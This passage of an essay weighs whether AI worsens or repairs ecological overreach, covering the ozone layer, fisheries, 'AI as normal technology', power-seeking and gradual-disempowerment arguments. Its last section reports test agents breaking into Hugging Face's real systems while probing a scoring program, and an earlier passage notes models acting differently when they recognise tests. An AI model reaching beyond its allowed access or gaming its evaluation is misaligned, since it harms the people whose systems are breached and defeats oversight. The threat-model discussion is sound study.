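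The ecologist Ben Phalan and his colleagues tested the idea in 2011 by counting birds and trees in Ghana and northern India. They found that more species would do better with high-yield farming next to untouched land than with wildlife-friendly farming spread over a larger area. But somebody has to protect the untouched land, because a farmer whose yields double has a good reason to plough more land if he can sell everything he grows.

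The manifesto's example of recovery is New England, where forest covered about half the land at the end of the 19th century and covers about 80 percent now. The forest returned partly because farming moved to the American Midwest, where settlers ploughed up the prairie, so some of the damage moved there too.

### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known version of this case for AI is *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), which Amodei wrote before his essay on technological adolescence. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He accepts that some steps would still be slow, since cells take time to grow and trials need patients. But he thinks a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that a large number of AI systems doing research would make such discoveries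 far more often. He also expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat.

In the essay, Amodei is less optimistic about power over people. He sees strong reasons to think AI will favour health, but no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. He therefore concedes much of the amplifier argument.

Environmental damage falls somewhere between disease and war. AI might find a substitute for a harmful chemical as easily as it finds a drug, but companies that sell such chemicals often hire lobbyists, and they might keep the substitute off the market for years.

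### The ozone layer, step by step

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were themselves an improvement on earlier refrigerants. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a pipe leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, and his colleagues found a CFC that didn't burn and wasn't poisonous. Manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

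**Detection.** In the early 1970s James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, sailed to Antarctica with a very sensitive detector he had invented and found CFCs in the air all along the route. He wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out why he was wrong. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before something removes it.

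Three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in 1985. They used an instrument designed in the 1920s, which the Survey had run at one station since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low ozone values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. The British team had the less advanced instrument but reported the hole first because they had kept measuring in one place and took the readings seriously.

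Chemists already knew of molecules that could replace CFCs, but these cost more and nobody had to buy them. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely. In this case, governments did much to make the substitutes competitive. By limiting the supply of CFCs, they raised the price of CFCs and ensured that makers of substitutes could count on customers.

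Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying through the Antarctic stratosphere to confirm that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, poorer countries got ten more years, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. They later tightened the cuts to a full phase-out and created a fund to help poorer members pay. Every country has now ratified the treaty, according to the UN World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*.

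The Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst, the layer over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. One mild year is weak evidence of recovery, because weather also changes the size of the hole. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*. They found that the changes at each altitude and in each month matched the pattern that models predict from falling CFC levels.

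Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost eighty years after the treaty. People stopped most of the damage but aren't replacing the ozone themselves. Sunlight is slowly making more as the old chlorine leaves the stratosphere.

The ozone repair also needed correcting. Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer, but some of them trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, ton for ton. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs as well. The ozone treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that continuing industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

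Monitoring has to continue as long as the treaty does. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than it should, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the excess to eastern China. Those emissions fell after the scientists published their findings. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO now warns the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

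Both sides have a fair claim to this success. Governments needed the chemistry to know what to ban, but without the ban, companies would have gone on selling a cheap product that worked well. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the ban, and by 2065 it had lost two-thirds of its ozone. The case shows that people need capability to correct overreach, but it is poor evidence that capability is enough. It was also an easy case in some ways, since only a few companies made most of the CFCs and their customers could switch without living very differently.

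### How better boats emptied the sea

Fishing shows how better tools can make overuse worse, and a simple model that fisheries scientists use helps explain why. For example, a fish stock might level off at 1,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, and grow fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 100 tonnes a year. The table shows where this stock and the catch settle, depending on the share of the fish that boats take each year.

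| Share caught each year | Fish left in the sea (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 750 | 75 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 30% | 250 | 75 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

Better boats help at first. Raising the share of the fish caught each year from 10 to 20 percent increases the annual catch the fleet can sustain from 75 to 100 tonnes. Suppose the fleet then buys sonar and takes 30 percent. It lands 150 tonnes in the first year, but the catch then sinks to 75. At 40 percent the fish disappear, even if the fleet adds no boats or days at sea.

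Something similar has happened in real fisheries. Ruth Thurstan, Simon Brockington and Callum Roberts (2010) studied 118 years of British trawling, from the age of sail to modern engines and electronics. Over that period, landings of bottom-living fish per unit of fishing power fell by 94 percent.

Large factory trawlers arrived off Newfoundland in the 1950s. They froze their catch on board, so they could stay at sea for weeks. The cod catch peaked at around 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Government scientists had partly relied on the trawlers' catch rates to estimate how many cod were left. Those rates stayed high because skippers with good equipment could find the last dense shoals, so the same equipment that depleted the cod also hid the decline from the scientists.

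AI now helps with detection too. Global Fishing Watch, which Google, the campaign group Oceana and others set up, uses machine learning to identify ship movements that suggest illegal fishing, as Andrew Revkin, a former *New York Times* reporter, recalls in *Good News for Earth*. Researchers who worked with the project applied AI to satellite images and reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels don't appear in public tracking systems. This information helps enforce fishing limits, but a coastguard still needs ships and a government that wants to make arrests.

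### Machines that want a cool planet

In his last years Lovelock, who had been wrong about the CFCs, placed his hopes in machines. He was already famous for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), written when he was 99, he predicted that machines far more intelligent than people would soon design themselves. He argued that they would keep forests and people alive out of self-interest, because heat would destroy the machines too and living things already cool the planet. His one exception to this optimism was the idea of letting adaptive computer systems evolve on military platforms, which he called potentially the deadliest yet.

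The ecology writer Herbert Girardet replies to Lovelock in *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, an article in The Ecologist. He asks how Lovelock could be so sure, when today's AI systems predict words from patterns in human language and show no sign of a sense of responsibility. He also thinks Lovelock paid too little attention to who controls AI. A few very rich people are competing to build it, and their data centres need ever more electricity.

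A simpler weakness in Lovelock's argument is that people don't want a hot planet either, and they have warmed it anyway. Rival machines, or rival companies running them, could fall into the same multipolar trap. A machine clever enough to manage the climate might also find a way to cool the Earth without forests.

Revkin offered a newer version this month as a hypothesis. He suggests that AI needs energy and information, and that a living planet will always hold more information than a dead one. When he tried the idea on Google's Gemini, its response listed strengths, but a chatbot's approval of its user's idea is little evidence for it. The hypothesis also assumes that AI will keep seeking new information. An AI that had already recorded a species' genome might have less reason to preserve the species.

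### What critics hope to gain from AI

Some critics of AI already use it for their own causes. Bendell (2025), a British scholar who expects modern societies to collapse, notes that activists use it to process data on pollution, deforestation and corruption and decide where to act. *Positive visions for AI* points out that negotiating, monitoring and enforcing agreements takes a great deal of human time, which AI could reduce. If so, AI would strengthen restraint directly, as the objection to the multiplication model of harm suggests.

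Lent has promised an article on the opportunities AI might offer people who want his kind of change. David Korten, another critic of corporate capitalism, shares Lent's hope that the danger will push people to change. In *Can AI's Threat Awaken Humanity in Time?*, published by Common Dreams, he writes that the threat from AI could be the most powerful incentive people have ever had to cooperate instead of competing. Nuclear weapons gave people a similar incentive, and governments signed some useful treaties but kept the weapons.

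In *AI in This World and the Next*, the historian Greg Anderson doubts that AI will rescue the present way of life and argues that thousands of years of experience favour radical change over technical fixes. That history can't settle the matter, because no earlier society could measure its own effect on the atmosphere. But societies that can measure it have so far acted on only some of the results.

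### Repair in time

Better tools can correct overreach only if repair outpaces damage early enough. Suppose people do 24 units of new damage a year, rising by 5 percent a year, and repair 6 units a year, rising by 10 percent. Annual repair takes about 30 years to catch up with annual damage, even though the optimists are right that repair is growing faster. By then, unrepaired damage has reached roughly 600 units, 25 times the new damage done in the first year. People have repaired all of it by about year 42.

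That good outcome depends on all the damage being reversible. If an ecosystem collapses permanently once unrepaired damage passes 300 units, it collapses after 14 years, while repair is still well behind. The ozone layer could recover after chemists and diplomats acted because the atmosphere makes new ozone. But northern cod have recovered only slightly since 1992, although fishing mostly stopped.

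Crawford would point to de-extinction, which he thinks people who regret extinctions should welcome. In 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences presented three "dire wolves", which were grey wolves with 20 gene edits. Better techniques might get closer to the original animal. But they need DNA, and many species vanish before anyone has collected a sample or even named them.

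## The view that institutions, not capability, set the effect

Repair can come too late if damage grows quickly, so it matters how fast AI adds to what people can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the increase will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually as people rebuilt their work and laws around them. They don't think AI is trivial, and they expect it to keep improving.

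Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate should focus less on intelligence and more on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people owe this ability more to their technology than to their brains, and that modern humans, who can change the climate, are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors. They start from much the same fact as the amplifier argument, but they expect organisations and laws to determine what happens next.

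### Speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the wider economy into stages, and they think something different holds back each one.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The large language model | Computing costs; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Application | A program that helps people write code | Unreliable results; know-how that nobody has written down |
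| Adoption | A hospital or law firm that uses such a program every day | Habits, training, safety rules, and the need to reorganise |

Putting AI to practical use is slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But the process took over two decades, because engineers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing on public roads.

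A program can also do well in tests but badly at work. Epic, an American hospital software company, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting doctors who had spotted the illness themselves. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors now want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy. If a program gets nine jobs in ten right but its errors are unpredictable, somebody has to check every job.

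Electricity is the standard example for adoption. The economic historian Paul David found that it did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

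The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good comparison, but he gives equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended early. Predicting the timing of AI's effects from one precedent is therefore risky.

The simple model of harm used earlier should count only the capability people use. Suppose people have 100 units of capability and AI could add 300. If people used all 300, harm would rise from 24 to 96. If they use a tenth of the 300, harm rises to about 31. But if they put another tenth into use each year, all 300 are in use after nine more years. Harm then reaches 96 if people still prevent only 20 percent of it, but falls back to 24 if they have learned to prevent 80 percent. Slow adoption delays the harm, and reduces it in the long run only if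 people use the time to get better at preventing it.

Some users don't face these delays. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI really is normal. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. For such cases they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find security flaws in their software. Their original essay leaves out military AI. Their argument about speed is therefore strongest for ordinary business and has little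 bearing on war or crime.

### Fast models, slower firms

AI systems have become more capable very quickly. METR, an American organisation that tests them, estimates the longest task a system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. METR has since cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, which is small compared with the more than threefold rise between these two models.

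Firms have moved more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was still 37 percent.

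These figures fit what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, with two reservations. First, four points in eight months is six points a year, and at that rate half of American firms would be using AI in less than five years. That is slower than the models are improving but faster than electricity spread. Second, a firm counts as a user whether it tries a chatbot occasionally or uses AI for half its paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to surveys that seem to show rapid adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

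*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with older technologies. Both sides expect a slow start, so the timing of the early effects can't settle the dispute. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they would be more likely to be wrong if AI systems were improving their own design. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, invention will speed up a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the other limits lie outside the software, and a better model does not by itself retrain a hospital's staff or change liability law.

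### Print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also look to institutions, but they compare AI with print and markets and say its effects will differ from those of steam or electricity. They argue that a large model is a way for people to use what others have already learned and written down, rather than an intelligent agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the ratings that workers gave the model's answers during its training.

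On this view, large models also condense a mass of detail into a form people can use, as prices and official statistics do. A shopper can respond to a bad harvest by looking at the price of bread, without knowing anything about farming. But such summaries lose information. Prices leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless a government taxes the emissions, and before the crash of 2008 central banks steered by a few key variables while trouble built up in the housing market. A large model tends to be most accurate about situations that are common in its training text and least accurate about rare ones, which is a worry if people use it to manage land. The safe way to prepare nardoo, which the Burke and Wills expedition never learned, is the sort of local knowledge that such a summary could easily lose.

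Farrell and his colleagues do not predict small effects. Print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They stress that people built other institutions to temper each of these technologies, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. People inside and outside the industries had to push for these institutions, which worked unevenly and needed constant revision.

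Farrell and colleagues explain well where large models' abilities come from, but their comparison of the models to library card catalogues is no longer a good guide to what people can do with them. They wrote that the models were no more like agents than card catalogues are, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI had built on such models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test (METR, August 2026).

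### The owners, not the AI

Joseph Jones, who teaches media ethics at West Virginia University, agrees that people shouldn't fear AI itself. In Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, he blames the companies that control it and how they make money. They collect data on people's habits, use AI to predict what will influence those people, and sell that influence. Insurers monitor customers' sleep apnoea machines and refuse to pay if customers use the machines wrongly. Facebook, he writes, used AI to find the amount of anger-inducing material that would keep people on the site longest.

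Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. In the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she says that putting AI products everywhere gives these companies power that goes beyond money. She adds that talk of a race with China helps them avoid scrutiny of military uses.

Jones and Khlaaf, like Narayanan and Kapoor, focus on people and organisations. But while Narayanan and Kapoor expect modest effects for years, because thousands of separate organisations have to change how they work, Jones and Khlaaf expect large effects from power that a few companies already have. Facebook's software, for example, began choosing what its users saw without their having to change how they worked or even decide to adopt AI.

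Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case that supports Jones here. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Then OpenAI introduced a switch that picks the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. People's habits had slowed adoption, and one company got around them by changing a default.

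Jones is less convincing about how much AI adds. An insurer needs only very simple software to check whether someone wore a breathing mask, and Jones doesn't compare the abuses he lists with what the same companies would have done without machine learning. He gives good reasons to worry about the owners, but those reasons would also apply if they used older tools.

### Where rules have worked

Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that companies will behave well unprompted. Their examples include American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, where firms were caught in multipolar traps, competing by cutting corners on safety until regulators made them bear the cost. In a more recent case, the self-driving car company Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence after poor safety results, and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

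Social media companies, by contrast, competed for attention, regulators were slow, and the market did not punish the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main difference from cars is how easily people can trace damage to a product. It is clear whose car hit a pedestrian, but researchers still argue about how social media feeds affect teenagers.

Ecological damage is often delayed and hard to trace to one source. Thousands of farms may contribute to one dead zone at sea, which may appear years later. Ecological damage also crosses borders. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into unsafe uses of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them. That makes sense for a faulty hospital system, but carbon dioxide from one country warms all the others, so each government has a reason to leave restraint to the others.

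A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't rule out laws on present-day problems, including environmental ones. They object mainly to emergency restrictions on who may build or publish AI models, because they think these would leave the technology in fewer hands.

### The reply from the amplifier side

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to the amplifier argument than the word "normal" suggests. In their original essay, they trace the most likely large-scale risks, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, to people who use AI for their own ends, and they call AI "an amplifier of existing instabilities". They say their concern is simply the current path of capitalism. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

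The dispute is over whether it helps that AI's effects have to pass through institutions. Critics who see AI as an amplifier say it doesn't help if those institutions already overreach. Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that AI reflects the logic of its deployment: "Embedded in extractive systems, it scales extraction." For example, a mining company might take ten years to adopt AI properly and then use it to open more mines.

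Electricity is not a reassuring precedent for AI. Power stations, cars and factory trawlers all spread over decades, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to, yet carbon dioxide still rose far past its planetary boundary and the Newfoundland cod still collapsed. Governments had plenty of time to act in both cases. They also had time to protect the ozone layer and used it, so slow adoption can help when people are willing to act.

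Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments often struggle to act. In their reply to Thompson, they describe an American federal government that has trouble legislating, funding programmes and coordinating its agencies. When they wrote, it had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and audits. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking than give the executive emergency powers, because better policymaking would also help with the next technology. This is reasonable, but it makes their optimism depend on a reform that hasn't happened.

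The problem is worse in countries with weaker states. A reader from Argentina, commenting on AI as Normal Technology, wrote that its view is only as reassuring as the state is capable, because it relies on capable regulators, working courts and organisations with spare capacity. If a forestry agency can't stop illegal logging now, the extra time from a slower arrival of AI won't fix that.

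## The view that the added power will not stay in human hands

Both sides of the dispute over institutions assume that people will keep running them. Some researchers doubt this, so they dislike the word "amplifier". An amplifier makes a person's voice louder, but an AI system that makes plans, acts on them and adjusts to the results could use its power for something nobody asked for.

Hagens has moved towards this view but has not quite given up his earlier one. He quotes Meadows's remark that tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them, but in the same essay he calls it a "fairytale" to think of AI as a tool like an engine or a microscope. He now thinks an AI system can do its task and still damage the world around it, whatever its owner intended.

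People inside the industry have similar doubts. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) wrote that a new model from Anthropic, the company he co-founded, sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. The company's tests had shown more "situational awareness", which includes noticing that it is being tested. That doesn't mean the model wants anything, but if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its owners can't rely on tests to learn what it will do in ordinary use.

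### What chimpanzees could not choose

A common argument for worrying about such systems compares people with other species. Carlsmith (2021) examines it closely in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. If intelligence explains the difference, people should think hard before building something more intelligent than themselves, just as chimpanzees would have been wise to think hard before building humans, if they could have.

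Carlsmith, a philosopher, calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. People have only limited control over other species, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. He notes, citing Henrich, that a lone human without education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. He thinks the most important difference is that people can shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees could not influence how humans evolved.

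If Henrich is right that shared know-how made humans powerful, a single isolated AI, however intelligent, is less worrying than the comparison between humans and other species suggests. But AI systems can share know-how too. Developers can copy a trained model thousands of times, and Carlsmith points out that artificial agents could form groups and invent technology of their own. A human corporation is also more capable than any of its members, but the abilities and values of its staff limit what it does. A corporation staffed entirely by AI systems wouldn't have those human limits.

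Carlsmith's main argument is narrower. He uses "power" to mean anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of goals. A system that plans well enough would therefore have a reason to gain and keep power, whatever its goal. Nuclear waste is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to stop people from doing so, as such a system might.

He breaks the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

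| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
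| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent the following year, and modest changes to the steps are enough to do that. Raising the third and fifth from 40 to 60 percent each brings the total to almost 12 percent. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, so its main use is to show where people disagree. Someone who thinks laws and engineering will catch most problems, for example, will put the third and fifth steps much lower.

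### Three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that one side's gain is the other's loss only when the power is power over others. Both sides can gain power to do things. For example, someone who discovers a cure for cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients. The reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power are reasons to seek power to do things, so the argument that people would end up worse off needs a further step.

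Bales separates three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives because, for example, they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer has much influence over where civilisation goes, though a person could still be healthy, rich and busy.

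Bales doubts that a takeover would bring about the worst of these losses, partly because an AI system would want to control people only if their work were useful to it or their resistance could hurt it. A weak system couldn't take control, and a very strong one might have no reason to. The danger would then come from systems between the two, and he isn't sure that such a range of capability exists. Force is also risky, because an AI system that attacked people might face other AI systems on their side. It might instead get what it wanted by trading, as countries often do. A system with a small goal, such as giving one piece of advice about a share price, has little reason to run civilisation.

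But being too weak to matter to an AI would not protect people much. A construction company will drain a wetland even though it needs nothing from the frogs there and has no reason to fear them. Bales accepts that very capable systems might change the world in ways that harm people, and that they would have less reason to avoid this if people had nothing to offer them. He thinks the most radical losses would require extremely powerful AI, for which the evidence is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly because people will act to prevent it.

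### When institutions no longer need people

People might also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its operator wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people. One reason is that people force them to, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. Another is that institutions need people. A café needs customers who have money, and most customers have it because somebody needs their work. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is a large part of why institutions serve people, and that people overlook it because institutions have always needed them.

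AI could remove the need for human managers and workers. If software makes good decisions faster than managers do, a company that keeps a manager in every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Employing people also means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and following safety rules, and software has few equivalent costs. Expectations may speed up the change, because if students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they stop paying for training in it, leaving fewer people who can do it well.

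People might not notice the loss of control at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people direct 95 units of a 100-unit economy and AI systems direct the other 5. If the human part grows by 3 percent a year and the AI part by 20 percent, after twenty years people direct about 172 units and AI systems about 192. People have about 80 percent more than before, but they direct less than half of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy as a whole looks rich.

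Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that killed off its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could outlive the people it harms. A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character ended up in the text that developers used to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues say that even models from other companies can now take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people posted the conversations themselves, so the case doesn't yet show an idea spreading without human help.

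States depend on people for taxes, for officials who apply the law with some judgment, and for soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits with "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil money and so have less need to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI models, draws the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly wealthy. Their citizens have little political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

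The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied a much longer period, reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. These cases suggest that a country's institutions before the money arrives matter a good deal, which supports the proposal's advice to tax AI early, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. But oil states still need some human officials, soldiers and engineers. A state that needed almost none would be new, so history offers little evidence about how it would behave.

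### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on institutions to check each other moves the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax AI's owners and pay everyone an income. But people who once paid for the state would then depend on it, so it would have more power over them just when it needed them less. Citizens could respond by demanding more direct democracy, but the result would then depend more on what people believe, which AI would also be shaping.

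Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. This can happen without anyone planning it, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out serious opposition, although history is full of strikes, movements and sudden reversals. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People also react to what they expect. Just as a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing, fear of AI could set off a political conflict long before AI could do what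 people fear.

He is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives opposition too little space, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss ways of pushing back and argue that these can backfire. They also describe how expectations lead some students to stop training. Expectations could therefore speed up the loss as well as stop it, and resistance probably has its best chance while companies and governments still need the people resisting.

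Another objection is that people will keep the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends the A-corp, a kind of company through which an AI agent could hold assets and be liable for what it does. Critics say that successful A-corps would accumulate resources at people's expense. *How to Count AIs* replies that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size until it had a good safety record. Voters could do so now. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later time, when people still vote but politicians rely on AI systems to interpret the law and recommend changes to it.

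Some AI safety researchers think the problem mostly goes away if developers can make an AI system serve its user faithfully. People could then ask their own systems whether a policy would take away their influence, and act on the answer. The blog post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes a related habit among alignment researchers of leaving the problem to future AI. Such advice would help people who own a capable system and have the means to act on it. But companies, ministries and armies also use AI, and systems that serve them faithfully will serve the public only as well as those organisations do.

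The disagreement therefore depends on how well institutions would treat people they didn't need. Pensioners and disabled people already get a good deal of support from states that don't depend on their work, which counts against the bleakest version of the argument. But they can vote, they have relatives who work, and younger taxpayers expect to be old one day. Nobody has seen how a state treats a whole population whose work it doesn't need.

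### What chatbot users give up

Early signs that power is leaving human hands would probably appear in how people use AI at work and at home. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot risked distorting users' picture of reality, replacing their values or leading them to act against those values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Even that low rate could affect many people every day at the scale of the largest chatbots.

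The study links these cases to the larger scenario through teams that combine people and AI. People will probably compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the mixed teams win because they are faster, and their members have stopped checking whether the results match what they value, important work could drift away from human values even though a person is still formally in charge. That link is a hypothesis, since the study measured conversations, most of which weren't part of any contest between teams.

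*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people can hand a task to AI without losing power, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations is still in charge if it can go back to scheduling them by hand. If nobody on the staff remembers how, the hospital has given up more control than it intended.

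### Agents that got out of their tests

Some real incidents in 2026 tested the view of AI as a tool. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models got into other organisations' real systems during tests that its staff had set up wrongly.

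By Lazar's criterion of effective control, OpenAI's agents were not tools during the attack, because the company wasn't controlling what they did. Bales may be right that systems with small goals would have little reason to seize control of civilisation, but these agents took access they weren't supposed to have just to do well on a test.

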